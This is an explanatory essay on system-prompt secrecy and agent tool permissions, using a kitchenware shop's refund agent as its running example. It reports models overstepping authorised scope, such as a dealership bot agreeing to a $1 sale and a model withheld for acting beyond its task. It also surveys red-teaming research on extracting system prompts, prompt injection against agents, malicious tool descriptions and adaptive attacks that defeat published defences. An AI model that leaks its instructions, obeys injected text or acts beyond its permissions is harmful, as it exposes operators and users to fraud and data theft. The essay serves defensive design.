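Model developers want the system prompt to outrank the user's messages, and both to outrank text that the agent retrieves, such as a web page or a gift note. This ranking is called the *instruction hierarchy*. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes it as a goal of training, not a feature of the model's architecture. The paper cites a 2024 study by Wallace and colleagues, who found that models often gave a developer's text the same priority as text from users and third parties. Training models on conflicting instructions made them more robust, but a model can still fail when an attack differs from anything in its training.

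The way a model produces text explains why. It writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, give the probability of a reply r, for a system prompt s and a user's query q, as a product:

P(r | s, q) = P(r₁ | s, q) × P(r₂ | s, q, r₁) × P(r₃ | s, q, r₁, r₂) × …

Every factor in the formula includes both the system prompt s and the query, and nothing in the formula makes the probability zero for a reply that copies s or breaks a rule in it. Training can only make such replies less likely, whereas a refund function can reject every amount over $50, however the customer words her request.

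Labeling text by its source doesn't guarantee that models will keep prompts secret or obey the rules in them either. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer a text's source more from how it sounds than from its label. Wang and colleagues put special symbols around the user's text so that GPT-4o-mini would treat it as data, then reran their extraction attack on multi-agent systems. The average similarity between the recovered and real system prompts fell only from 0.755 to 0.753, where 1 is the highest possible score.

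### The NEVAN audit

Serpa and colleagues' NEVAN project tested the hierarchy across a catalogue of models. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and told it never to reveal the code in any form, including through translations or games. An AI agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, steered by a researcher, then tried to persuade the model to reveal the code. Software between them blanked out the code in every reply and reported to the agent only whether it had succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

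The models came from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. The researchers removed duplicates and froze the list at 363 entries on 6 October 2026. The agent got the code from 296 of them, or 82%. Another 50 answered its messages but kept the code secret. The researchers could not test the remaining 17, for example because a model produced only audio or required an age check. Excluding those 17, 86% leaked the code.

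Most of these models revealed their codes quickly. Techniques the researchers already had worked on 234 of them, and a literature search led to two more. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and added 59. About nine in ten of the successful conversations took a single message. Many of those messages asked the model to translate or reword its instructions, which it may have handled as an ordinary language task without detecting the conflict with those instructions. After the agent's solo work, the researcher steered it through about 2,700 more conversations, which produced only one more code.

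The newest models from several leading companies were among those that held out:

| Company | Gave up the code | Kept the code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
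| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | None |

Training has probably improved at the first four companies, but release dates don't fully explain the results. GPT-5 kept the code secret, while the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed it. Hermes 3 405B, which builds on Meta's Llama 3.1 from 2024, also kept it secret, although the smaller Hermes 3 70B did not. A business that picks a cheaper model for its agent has little reason to expect it to resist as well as the newest models do.

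The 50 models that passed the test are not proven safe either. They faced only one attacker, whose own model revealed its code when it was the target. A stronger attacker might do better. The researchers also counted only exact copies as leaks, so they did not count a partial leak from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. They noticed that differences in how that model responded might let an attacker test guesses about the code.

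The 82% is the share of models that leaked at least once, not how often they leak. The researchers did not repeat their attempts, so the figure doesn't show how reliably each would work. A model that refused 99 requests and granted the hundredth would count the same as one that always complied. This is a fair standard for secrecy, because a customer who gets the prompt once can post it online. Frequency matters more for refunds, since the shop loses money each time the model wrongly grants one.

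The code was also meaningless. A model might be more careful with text its prompt describes as an API key or a patient's record, a question Serpa and colleagues leave to later work. The test also used no tools, so a model that gave up the code might still refuse to call `issue_refund` for $300. That refund is plainly over the limit, whereas it is less obvious that translating the prompt would reveal the code. NEVAN is therefore strong evidence that users can get most models to break an instruction in the prompt, but weaker evidence about any particular instruction.

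### Extraction from agents

NEVAN's prompt was only a few sentences long, but a commercial agent may have thousands of tokens of instructions and tool specifications and show its user only a final answer. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested whether these differences make extraction harder. They gave GPT-4o 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from a persona of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts that could exceed 4,000, and tried an existing attack. The longer and more structured the prompt was, the less the recovered text resembled it. The attack also did worse when software removed the model's reasoning and tool calls, leaving only its answer.

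An attacker who adapts can partly overcome this. Li and colleagues built a method that reconstructs a prompt section by section, using the results so far to choose the next question. On average it recovered 31% of the keywords that carry a prompt's structure, such as domain terms and constraints, compared with 20% for the best earlier method. One target was a warehouse bot with three tools and an instruction to check the demand forecast when stock fell below ten units. The reconstruction included all three tools and the threshold, but it also listed duties that the real prompt never mentioned, which an attacker would have had trouble telling from real ones.

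Length alone may not protect a prompt. Das and colleagues used one attack on GPT-4.1 and extracted 80% of the prompts in a longer set, but 68% and 30% in two shorter sets. The pattern reversed on GPT-4, where they extracted 46% of the longer prompts and 86% and 97% of the shorter ones. In any case, the shop's six sentences and three specifications are closer to the simple prompts Li and colleagues tested than to the commercial ones.

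Tool specifications seem to leak less readily than prompts. Wang and colleagues' attack identified the tools in multi-agent systems with an average accuracy of 71% on Llama 3.1 70B, 57% on GPT-4o and 35% on GPT-4o-mini. The average was 54% on ten CrewAI applications and 59% on ten Coze applications. Models sometimes described tools that did not exist, so Wang and colleagues asked several times and kept the answers that agreed. They scored whether the attack identified the right tool, which is easier than recovering the tool's exact parameters. The models they tested are from 2024, and newer ones may describe their tools more accurately or refuse more often.

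An agent can leak its prompt through a tool call even if its chat replies don't reveal it. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) connected their own tool to six coding agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot. One of the tool's parameters was for hidden context. The models often filled it in much as they would fill in the city for a weather tool, and whoever ran the tool could read the result.

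Xie and colleagues tried this on 25 pairings of an agent with a model. In 18 of them, their method recovered more than any of the chat-based attacks they compared it with. Five of the agents offered GPT-5, and with that model no method extracted anything from four of them, which fits GPT-5's resistance in NEVAN. Most of these companies keep their prompts private, so Xie and colleagues had no originals to check against. They instead scored each method against the combined sentences recovered by all the methods, so a method could get a perfect score without recovering the whole prompt.

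Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved differently in Copilot, where the tool-based method recovered only 13% of the known sentences and the best chat-based attack recovered 87%. Xie and colleagues think the model filtered its tool calls more strictly than its chat replies. A developer who wants to keep a prompt private has to guard both tool calls and chat replies.

The shop's customers can't connect tools to its agent or see the arguments of its calls, so they can't use this method. Agents that accept outside tools are more exposed, and so are their users. Jia, Wang and colleagues (*ContextLeak*, 2026) designed a malicious tool to collect a user's messages, conversation history and list of installed tools. They trained a model to write the tool's name and description, rewarding it when a test agent chose the tool and passed its own context to it. They report that the resulting tools also work on agents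 that run a different model from the one used in training.

Leaks from real products are common as well. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions) vulnerable to prompt extraction. They also point to public collections of system prompts from more than 30 AI products, some with details of the tools. Li and colleagues took test prompts from such collections, and Xie and colleagues used one collection as a reference. Nobody outside the companies can be sure that every prompt in these collections is exact.

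### Refusal instructions, filters and decoys

A developer's easiest defence is to tell the model to refuse requests for its prompt. Das and colleagues added such an instruction to the prompts of five models and tried three extraction attacks. On GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, the attacks' success rate fell from between 29% and 99% to zero. On Google's Gemma 2, it stayed between 65% and 75%. Putting safety instructions both before and after the prompt worked better on Gemma 2, but the attacks still succeeded 19% to 68% of the time. The exact figures for the single instruction deserve some caution, because for each model and set of prompts, Das and colleagues report the same success rate for all three attacks.

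The zeros were also measured on a small set of attacks. Every prompt in NEVAN contained a refusal instruction, but GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 both revealed the code to an attacker that could keep changing its approach. Wang and colleagues found that refusal prompts lowered their overall extraction score only from 0.743 to 0.704, with no improvement for tools. A refusal instruction will stop casual attempts, but it depends on the model ranking it above the attacker's messages, which is the ranking the attacker is trying to change.

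An output filter avoids this weakness because it runs in ordinary software after the model replies. Das and colleagues' filter replaces a reply with a refusal if it contains the whole prompt or any run of the prompt's words longer than a set limit. With the filter in place, the attacks extracted at most 2% of the prompts from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Most results for the other models were below 8%, though one attack extracted 32% of the prompts in one set from Llama 3.

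A filter that searched for the exact code would have stopped every successful reply in NEVAN, because a reply counted as successful only if it contained the code. Such filters suit secrets that have only one form, such as a payment key, although the shop should keep those out of the prompt anyway. Rules are harder to filter because they can be reworded. The shop's prompt says "Customers may have refunds on their own orders, up to $50." If the model tells a customer that anything above fifty dollars goes to a colleague, it has revealed the rule without quoting it. A filter that looked for the meaning could catch this, but it would also block an answer that honest customers need.

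A reconstructed prompt can keep most of the original's meaning while sharing little of its wording. Li and colleagues' reconstructions scored 75 out of 100 on average for similarity of meaning, but only 5 on BLEU, which measures shared sequences of words. Das and colleagues' tests overstate how well their filter prevents such leaks, because the attacks tried to obtain a word-for-word copy, which is what the filter is designed to detect. The tests also counted an attack as successful only if the reply scored at least 0.9 for similarity to the whole prompt, so a reply that disclosed only the $50 limit would have counted as a failed attack.

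A filter also cannot stop customers from inferring a rule from the agent's behavior, as the two who asked for $45 and $60 did. Inference works well for a single number but much less well for a long prompt. Li and colleagues tried three existing methods that reconstruct a prompt from the model's answers to harmless requests, such as asking it to introduce itself, and recovered between 0.3% and 10% of the structural keywords.

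Xie and colleagues' finding means that filters also have to cover tool calls. Checking a new tool's description before connecting it may not be enough. Xie and colleagues tested their tool's description with a detector of unnatural text and with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise prompt injection, and both classified it as benign. They recommend training models to keep sensitive text out of every kind of output. Until that works reliably, a runtime can at least search the arguments of calls to outside tools for passages from the prompt.

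Some developers add a decoy, a false prompt for attackers to find. Li and colleagues put dummy prompts and reminders into one of their five levels, and the existing attack did worse there than on the level below. But the prompts at that level were about 100 tokens longer, so it's unclear how much the decoys contributed. A decoy could mislead a competitor who wants to copy the prompt, but someone trying to cheat the refund policy could discover that a stated limit is false by asking for a refund.

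A developer can instead rewrite the prompt so that it has the same effect on the model but is hard for a person to read. This hides the original wording from anyone who extracts the prompt, but it doesn't hide the agent's behaviour. A competitor could also use the extracted prompt without understanding it, by pasting it into an agent that runs on the same model.

### Staying within the task

There is less evidence about rules that govern actions. Serpa and colleagues describe two cases. In 2023, a Chevrolet dealership's sales bot agreed to sell a new Tahoe for $1 after a user told it to agree with anything the customer said, and the vendor withdrew the bot. In 2024, a player in a game called Freysa convinced an AI agent to transfer a $47,000 prize pool. Both cases involve models that are now old, and Freysa invited people to try to persuade the agent, but they show that users can persuade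 a model to break rules about money as well as rules about secrecy.

Newer models have not ended the problem. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such a model might overstep in one task out of ten or one out of ten thousand, and the difference would matter a great deal to a shop. But OpenAI presumably did not consider the failures trivial, since it dropped the release over them.

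GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line, kept its code secret in NEVAN. The two models may differ a good deal, and the tests are different too. An order never to reveal a code is explicit, so the model only has to rank it above the user's request, but the limits of a task often go unstated. The customer who wants $38 back for a cracked kettle doesn't add that the agent should leave her other orders alone. A model can rank every instruction correctly and still overstep, because none of them mentioned the step it took. If the agent mistakenly refunded $38 on another of her orders, it would break neither the $50 limit nor the rule that customers may have refunds only on their own orders, so a refund function that checked only those two rules would pay.

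## How much disclosure helps an attacker

Users can extract the prompt from most models, so the cost of openness depends on what an attacker can do with the text that she couldn't do without it. Researchers usually score attacks by their *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves her goal. The gain from disclosure is the difference between two of these rates:

gain = success rate with the prompt or tool specifications − success rate without them

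Both rates have to come from the same agent, with the same goal and the same number of attempts. Li and colleagues call the difference between the rates *adversarial utility* when the attacker uses an extracted copy of the prompt.

### An invented example

The kitchenware shop's $50 refund limit exists only in the agent's prompt. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 1,000 cheats who haven't read the prompt each try once to get a $300 refund, and 100 succeed. Another 1,000 read it first, learn that staff can approve larger refunds, and write their stories to fit. Of these, 400 succeed, so reading the prompt raises the success rate by 30 percentage points.

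The shop then moves the limit into the refund function, which checks the shop's own records for staff approval. The model is as easy to fool as before and makes the same 100 and 400 forbidden calls, but the function rejects them all, so both success rates and the gain are now zero.

A real check may have bugs. If p is the chance that the model makes a forbidden call and q is the chance that the call gets past the check, the success rate is p × q. The middle row of this table shows a check that misses one forbidden call in 50:

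| Where the shop enforces the limit | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Refund function that misses 1 call in 50 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.6 points |
| Refund function that misses none | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

In the first two rows, cheats who have read the prompt do four times as well as those who haven't. The shop loses far less money in the second row, but a study that reported only this ratio would make disclosure look equally harmful in both.

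The example assumes that reading the prompt raises p but not q. It could raise q too, for instance if the mention of staff approval leads a cheat to steal a staff member's password. The example also leaves out refunds that the rules allow. A cheat who claims $38 for an undamaged kettle will get past the function, and the prompt may help her make the claim more convincing.

### What an extracted prompt added

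Li and colleagues measured adversarial utility on GPT-4o, using the same 150 prompts they had used to test extraction. Their follow-up attack was a prompt injection that tried to make the model print a fixed phrase. It succeeded 13.3% of the time without an extracted prompt, 76.7% with the text their own method had recovered, and between 40.7% and 70.7% with text from five other extraction methods.

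The attack scored 63 points higher with the extracted prompt, but Li and colleagues also changed the attack's wording, which might have improved the result whatever text followed. The version without the extracted prompt bluntly told the model to ignore its instructions, while the other version asked for the phrase as an acknowledgement and then added the extracted text.

The results for the weaker extraction methods support this suspicion. One method had recovered hardly any of the prompts' structural keywords, yet the rise with its text was still 27 points. Another did slightly better in the attack than a method that had recovered twice as many keywords. Li and colleagues argue that the attack needs only the critical constraints and tolerates errors elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but a text with almost none of the keywords is unlikely to contain many of the constraints.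 Li and colleagues could have separated the two effects by using the new wording with an unrelated text. They also didn't run the attack with the real prompts, so the experiment can't show what an attacker would gain if a developer published one.

Li and colleagues ran a second test on six agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers. The attacker owned a website and wanted visiting agents to abandon their users' tasks. Without an extracted prompt, the attacker told the agent in general terms to finish. An extracted prompt let the attacker name the specific action the agent uses to stop, which is the sort of detail a tool specification contains. The researchers report that this made the attack much more effective.

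The abstract's average improvement of 30.5% in adversarial utility on agents compares the paper's extraction method with other methods. It does not measure how much disclosure helps an attacker who would otherwise have no prompt. The equivalent improvement for GPT-4o is only 6 points, from 70.7% with the best rival method to 76.7% with the paper's.

### Names and tool details

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment that changed one fact at a time. The researchers attacked a GPT-4o banking agent from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated agents. The planted message claimed to be from the user and asked the agent to email the user's personal data to the attacker.

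The attack succeeded 12.7% of the time when the message addressed "the model" and came from "the user". Adding the user's real name raised this to 15.8%, adding the model's name raised it to 14.3%, and adding both raised it to 16.8%. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the gain from both names as 4.1%, meaning percentage points, which is a relative increase of about a third. With either name wrong, the rate fell to 11.1%.

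This comparison is clean, but it tested names rather than prompts or tool schemas. The benchmark's banking section has only 16 user tasks, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance. The lower rate for wrong names suggests that a wrong guess can hurt the attack. If the same is true of tools, a published specification would help the attacker partly by preventing wrong guesses.

AgentDojo includes a pair of attacks that come closer to testing knowledge of tools. The first, Important Messages, is a message that claims to come from the user. The second, Tool Knowledge, is the same attack with additional context, as *PromptArmor* (2025) describes it, and spells out which tools to call and with what parameters. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against indirect injection, reports how both attacks did against undefended agents:

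| Model | Important Messages | Tool Knowledge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% | 32.9% | −0.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.1% | 18.8% | −3.3 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 17.1% | +6.2 points |

The tool details made no difference on Gemini and helped attackers only against the smallest model, which was tested on just two of the benchmark's four sections. This may be because the model can work out the right call from the specifications already in its input. An attacker who asks in ordinary words for a list of all customers may not need to know that the tool is named `export_customers`.

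Other results from the same benchmark suggest the opposite. In *AgentSentry* (2026), Tool Knowledge succeeded 73.6% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo and 60.7% of the time on Qwen3-Max, a newer and much more capable model. The three kinds of attack the paper tested had an average success rate of no more than 39% on any model, so Tool Knowledge must have beaten each of the other two by at least 30 points on GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of that lead may come from differences in wording, but it's too large to dismiss. The value of tool details seems to vary a lot between models.

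Models also differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) tested attacks that plant something for an agent to act on later, varying how the attack was presented while keeping the task and the requested action the same. Success ranged from about 13% on GPT-5.4 to about 94% on a Qwen model, whereas the best and worst presentations were only about 15 points apart. A comparison between an informed attacker in one paper and an uninformed attacker in another could therefore mostly reflect differences between the models tested.

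Knowing an agent's other tools helps an attacker who supplies a tool of her own, but an attack can gain much of its effect without that knowledge. *ToolTweak* (2025) describes an attack in which she rewrites her tool's description so that agents choose it over its competitors. Agents chose the tool about 20% of the time without the attack, around 60% when the attacker knew neither the users' requests nor the competing tools, and around 80% when she knew both.

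The *AttriGuard* tests also included CaMeL, a defence outside the model that isolates the agent's decisions about tools from the untrusted text it reads. Against CaMeL, both AgentDojo attacks succeeded 0% of the time, with or without tool details. But the Gemini agent completed only 38% of its ordinary tasks with CaMeL when not under attack, compared with 58% without a defence.

### Attackers who know the defence

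An attacker may also learn which defences a developer uses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had allowed attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They chose an attack method suited to each defence, gave it plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences rely on prompting: one marks text by its source, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an automated search for better wording succeeded more than 95% of the time.

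Nasr and colleagues followed Kerckhoffs in assuming that the attacker knows the system's design. Their results are a good reason to distrust any defence that has been tested only against fixed attacks, but they don't show how much this knowledge helped. Measuring that would have required a comparison with an equally persistent attacker who didn't know the design. They noticed that the attacks that beat the prompting defences were of the same types as those that beat undefended models. This suggests that persistence mattered more than knowing the design, at least for those defences.

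*AttriGuard* describes a similar test with more detail about the attacker's information. An attacking model received a description of the defence and feedback on which calls it had blocked, and could make up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. These are the results on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a further run of up to 500 attempts:

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Informed attacker, 200 attempts | Informed attacker, 500 attempts |
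|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

The first three defences try to detect injected instructions. AttriGuard runs the model a second time, with the commanding tone removed from the outside text, and blocks any tool call that the second run doesn't repeat. It did much better than the others, but the test came from its own developers.

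Going from fixed attacks to 200 attempts gives the attacker a description of the defence, feedback and many more tries. Going from 200 to 500 gives only more tries, and it added at most about 8 points. That gain doesn't show how much the description contributed, because most successful attacks needed far fewer than 200 attempts, and half of those on MELON needed about ten or fewer.

Tailoring an attack can help even without new disclosure. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares fixed attacks with automatically generated ones. In its shopping tasks, the generated attacks raised the success rate against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent from 28.9% to 40.6%. With PIGuard in place, they raised it from 0% to 13.3%. Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rise was only about two percentage points. An experiment that let only the informed attacker tailor her messages would wrongly attribute this improvement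 to disclosure.

Disclosure may give an attacker little help if the model has few choices. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) reports attacks on Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of actions instead of writing text. The strongest attacker could see those probabilities, which most real attackers could not, and use them to revise the attack. The success rate nearly doubled, but only from 1.8% to 3.5%. A fixed set of actions still doesn't replace permission checks, because the set may include the action the attacker wants.

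### The parameter Copilot disclosed

*CoSnitch* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes how an assistant's answers helped researchers find a serious flaw. The researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot Personal how someone could make it run a prompt automatically. Copilot replied that this was impossible and explained why. The researchers kept asking about its explanations, and in one of them Copilot disclosed an undocumented URL parameter and the protections that were supposed to have disabled it.

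The parameter still worked, and the researchers built a link containing it. Anyone who clicked the link while signed in to Copilot would run the attacker's prompt without confirming anything. Combined with other weaknesses, this let an attacker collect data from the email, files and calendar that the victim had connected to Copilot and send it to an outside server. Varonis reported the chain to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that criminals used the chain.

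Copilot's answers sped up the discovery, because each one narrowed the search and the researchers didn't have to reverse-engineer the service. The researchers might have found the parameter anyway by experimenting with links, but probably not as quickly. The case therefore supports the argument that secrecy is useful for delaying attackers, particularly since the flaw stayed open for about eight months after Varonis reported it.

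The flaw was that Microsoft's service accepted the parameter and ran a prompt the user hadn't approved. Even if Copilot had refused to discuss its links, the URL would have worked for anyone who found it another way. Once the service rejects the parameter, Copilot can disclose it without putting users' email at risk. It's unclear whether Copilot got the information from its prompt or its training data. If it came from training, hiding the prompt would not have prevented the disclosure.

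Lior Adar, who did the research, draws a similar conclusion in *Copilot Exposed Its Own Vulnerabilities When Prompted* (Alger, 2026). He advises organisations to disconnect apps their assistants don't need and to "assume the trust boundary between legitimate and injected prompts will be broken".

### An experiment that would settle it

Someone could measure the gain from disclosure directly by building one agent, such as the shop's, and attacking it under six conditions. The attacker would have one of three levels of information:

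- what any visitor can read on the shop's website
- the website and the tool specifications
- the website, the tool specifications and the system prompt

At each level, the agent would run once with the shop's rules stated only in its prompt, and once with a runtime that checks every call against the signed-in user's permissions. The model, the tools and the attacker's budget would stay the same in every run.

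Two papers already use parts of this design. The attacker in *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) can inspect the public tool interface but not the private instructions, which matches the middle level. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) defines two attackers who differ only in whether they have rough descriptions of the agent's other tools.

The attackers at the lower levels should also receive unrelated text, so that all the attackers have material of the same length, and all of them should be free to tailor their messages. This would avoid the problem with Li and colleagues' test, in which the wording changed along with the information. The researchers would also have to decide whether to block extraction, since an attacker who starts with only the website may get the prompt during the chat. Blocking it would show how much the information helps an attacker, while allowing it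 would show how much the shop gains in practice by not publishing, which could be much less.

Testers should count a success only when the shop's records show that money moved or a file left, and should count the model's forbidden calls separately. Those two counts give estimates of p and q. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a 15% success rate from a 20% one, testers would need about 900 independent attempts in each condition, or 5,400 across all six. They should also repeat the whole test on several models.

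If disclosure raised the attack success rate from 15% to 40% without the permission checks but left it at zero with them, the shop could publish both texts without making forbidden refunds or exports noticeably easier. Zero successes in 900 attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of about one in 300. If disclosure still raised the success rate with the checks on, attackers would be using the texts to find gaps in the checks, and the shop could identify those gaps from the logs of the successful attempts and close them.

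## Knowing that a tool exists and being permitted to use it

A cheat who has read the shop's specifications knows that `export_customers` exists, but that alone doesn't get her the customer list. Developers can control four facts about a tool separately:

- a person knows that the tool exists
- the model receives the tool's specification
- the runtime can reach the tool, because it has the code and a working credential
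- a particular principal may use the tool on a particular object

Publishing the specification of the shop's export tool changes only whether users know the tool exists. Leaving the specification out of the model's input means the model isn't offered the tool, and deleting the export credential stops the tool from working. None of these changes determines who is permitted to use it, which depends on each person's role and on who placed each order.

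### Three tools and three roles

Suppose the shop has published all three specifications. Customers talk to an agent with two tools, while staff and managers share an internal agent with all three. Managers may do anything that staff may do.

| Tool | Role | Knows of it | Model receives its specification | Runtime can reach it | What this person may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find_order` | Customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Look up her own orders |
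| `find_order` | Staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Look up any order |
| `find_order` | Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | Look up any order |
| `issue_refund` | Customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refund her own orders, up to $50 without approval |
| `issue_refund` | Staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refund any order and approve larger refunds |
| `issue_refund` | Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refund any order and approve larger refunds |
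| `export_customers` | Customer | Yes | No | No | Nothing |
| `export_customers` | Staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| `export_customers` | Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | Export all customer records |

A staff member can see the export tool but is not permitted to use it. If she asks the internal agent for a customer list, the model may well call `export_customers`, since it has the specification and the tool produces what she asked for. The runtime then looks up her role, rejects the call and returns an error explaining that only managers may export records. The model passes this on, so she knows to ask a manager. The model proposed a forbidden action, but this is not a security failure because the runtime blocked it.

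Permission can also exist without the other facts. A manager who opens the customer chat at home is still entitled to export records, but the model there has no export specification and the runtime has no export credential, so she has to use the internal page.

For the customer's two tools, permission depends on the object. She may look up order K-20417 because she placed it, but not K-20418, which belongs to a stranger. If the system checked only whether customers may use `find_order`, she could read both.

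### Listing a tool and calling it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) separates seeing a tool from using it. *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's July 2026 version, defines a request for each. An agent's software sends `tools/list` to get the names, descriptions and parameter schemas of a server's tools. To use a tool, it sends `tools/call` with a name and arguments.

The server may tailor the list to the credentials that come with the request, for instance by returning only the tools the caller has permission to use. The shop's server could therefore leave `export_customers` out of the list it gives to staff. But the list doesn't restrict what anyone can request. In its announcement of the new version, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that every request now stands alone and that asking for a server's capabilities first is optional. A program that has never seen the list can still send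 this request, shown here in shortened form:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "export_customers", "arguments": {}}}
```

If the server filters its tool list but runs every call it receives, this request produces the file. A customer can't send the request from the chat window, but she may get the model to write the name of a tool it never received, and a runtime that doesn't check the call would forward it. If the shop opened its server to other people's agents, as the design company Figma does, anyone with a login could write the request by hand. The specification therefore also requires servers to implement "proper access controls", but leaves developers to decide what is proper for each tool.

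Web developers have long made the same mistake, for example by showing an export button only to administrators while the server runs the export for anyone who requests the right address. OWASP calls this broken function level authorisation in its list of API risks. A tool specification gives an attacker the tool's exact name and parameters, whereas she may have to guess the address of a hidden web page. The remedy in both cases is for the server to check the caller's role on every request.

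Caching is another reason to check the call itself. Tool lists now include a hint about how long software may reuse them, and the specification's example allows five minutes. If a manager moves to another job at noon, her software may keep listing `export_customers` until 12:05, but a server that checks her role on each call can reject an export immediately. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes, each result also includes a setting for whether shared intermediaries may cache it. If the shop wrongly labeled the managers' list as public, staff might receive it and learn about the tool, but they couldn't use it if the server checked their calls.

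The new version also puts the tool's name in a header, so a gateway in front of the server can allow or block a call without reading its body. This is enough to stop staff from calling `export_customers`, but checking a refund also requires the order number and the amount. A server can mark some arguments for the caller's software to copy into headers, but only if they are text, whole numbers or true-or-false values. The shop's `amount_usd` doesn't qualify because its type is `number`. The shop could state the amount in whole cents, or check it in the refund function, which already receives all the arguments.

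The server could reject a forbidden call with the same "unknown tool" error it uses for names that don't exist, so that the caller can't tell whether the tool is real. That might be suitable for customers if the shop wanted to hide the tool's existence, but it's a poor choice for staff, who need to know that a manager can help. Under MCP, software should pass errors from a tool's own execution to the model so that it can correct itself, but passing on errors such as "unknown tool" is optional.

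### Registration and authorisation in Agentao

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source runtime that makes the same distinction. Registering a tool makes it visible to the model and callable through the runtime, while a separate authorisation step determines whether a particular call may go ahead. Developers can shorten the list of tools the model receives, but Agentao relies on the authorisation step for enforcement.

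Agentao takes these steps, in order, for each valid call:

1. Deny the call if it fails a fixed safety check.
2. Deny it if the agent is in read-only mode and the tool isn't marked as read-only.
3. Deny it if it matches a prohibition set for the current run.
4. Go through the rules set by the application or user. The first one that matches decides whether to allow the call, ask for confirmation or deny it.
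5. If none matches, go through the rules of the current permission mode in the same way.
6. If there is still no match, ask for confirmation if the tool requires it, and otherwise allow the call.

The shop could prohibit `export_customers` in every customer chat at step 3. At step 4 it could deny refunds on other people's orders, ask for confirmation of refunds above $50, and allow the rest. The customer's $38 refund on her own kettle would pass the first three steps and be allowed at step 4. A $300 refund on her own order would need confirmation.

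The ownership rule has to come before the $50 rule. Otherwise, a $300 refund on a stranger's order would go to someone for approval instead of being refused, and that person might approve it. The shop also has to send confirmation requests to staff. Agentao passes each request to the application it runs in, which may show it to whoever is using the agent. That works when people use an agent on their own files, but in the shop it would let the customer approve her own refund.

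Prohibitions come before rules that allow calls, so a programmer who adds a rule at step 4 allowing every tool, perhaps during testing, can't accidentally give customers the export. But that rule would bypass steps 5 and 6, including any confirmation a tool normally requires.

Step 6 is a weak point. Jin and colleagues say the procedure refuses a call when authority is ambiguous, yet its last line allows any call that no rule covers unless the tool requires confirmation. If the shop added a fourth tool and forgot both the rule and the confirmation setting, every call to it would go through. The shop could prevent this by ending its rules with one that denies everything else.

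The rules can refer to the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the runtime, but they have no separate field for the principal. The shop would have to record the signed-in account in the runtime's state. Its rules would have to read the account from there and not from an argument, because the model writes the arguments.

One of the paper's own examples makes this mistake. A support agent can send replies to customers, and the rule for the sending tool allows a call only if its `confidence` argument is at least 0.9. Jin and colleagues present this as separating the model's judgment from the application's authorisation. But the model supplies the confidence value, so an injected instruction could cause it to write 0.95. The same problem would arise if `issue_refund` had a staff approval field that the model filled in and the runtime accepted without checking. A better rule would use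 something the model can't write, such as an approval in the shop's records.

Jin and colleagues' paper on Agentao is useful as a worked design, but they did not measure how often Agentao's checks stop attacks or block legitimate work.

### When possession is permission

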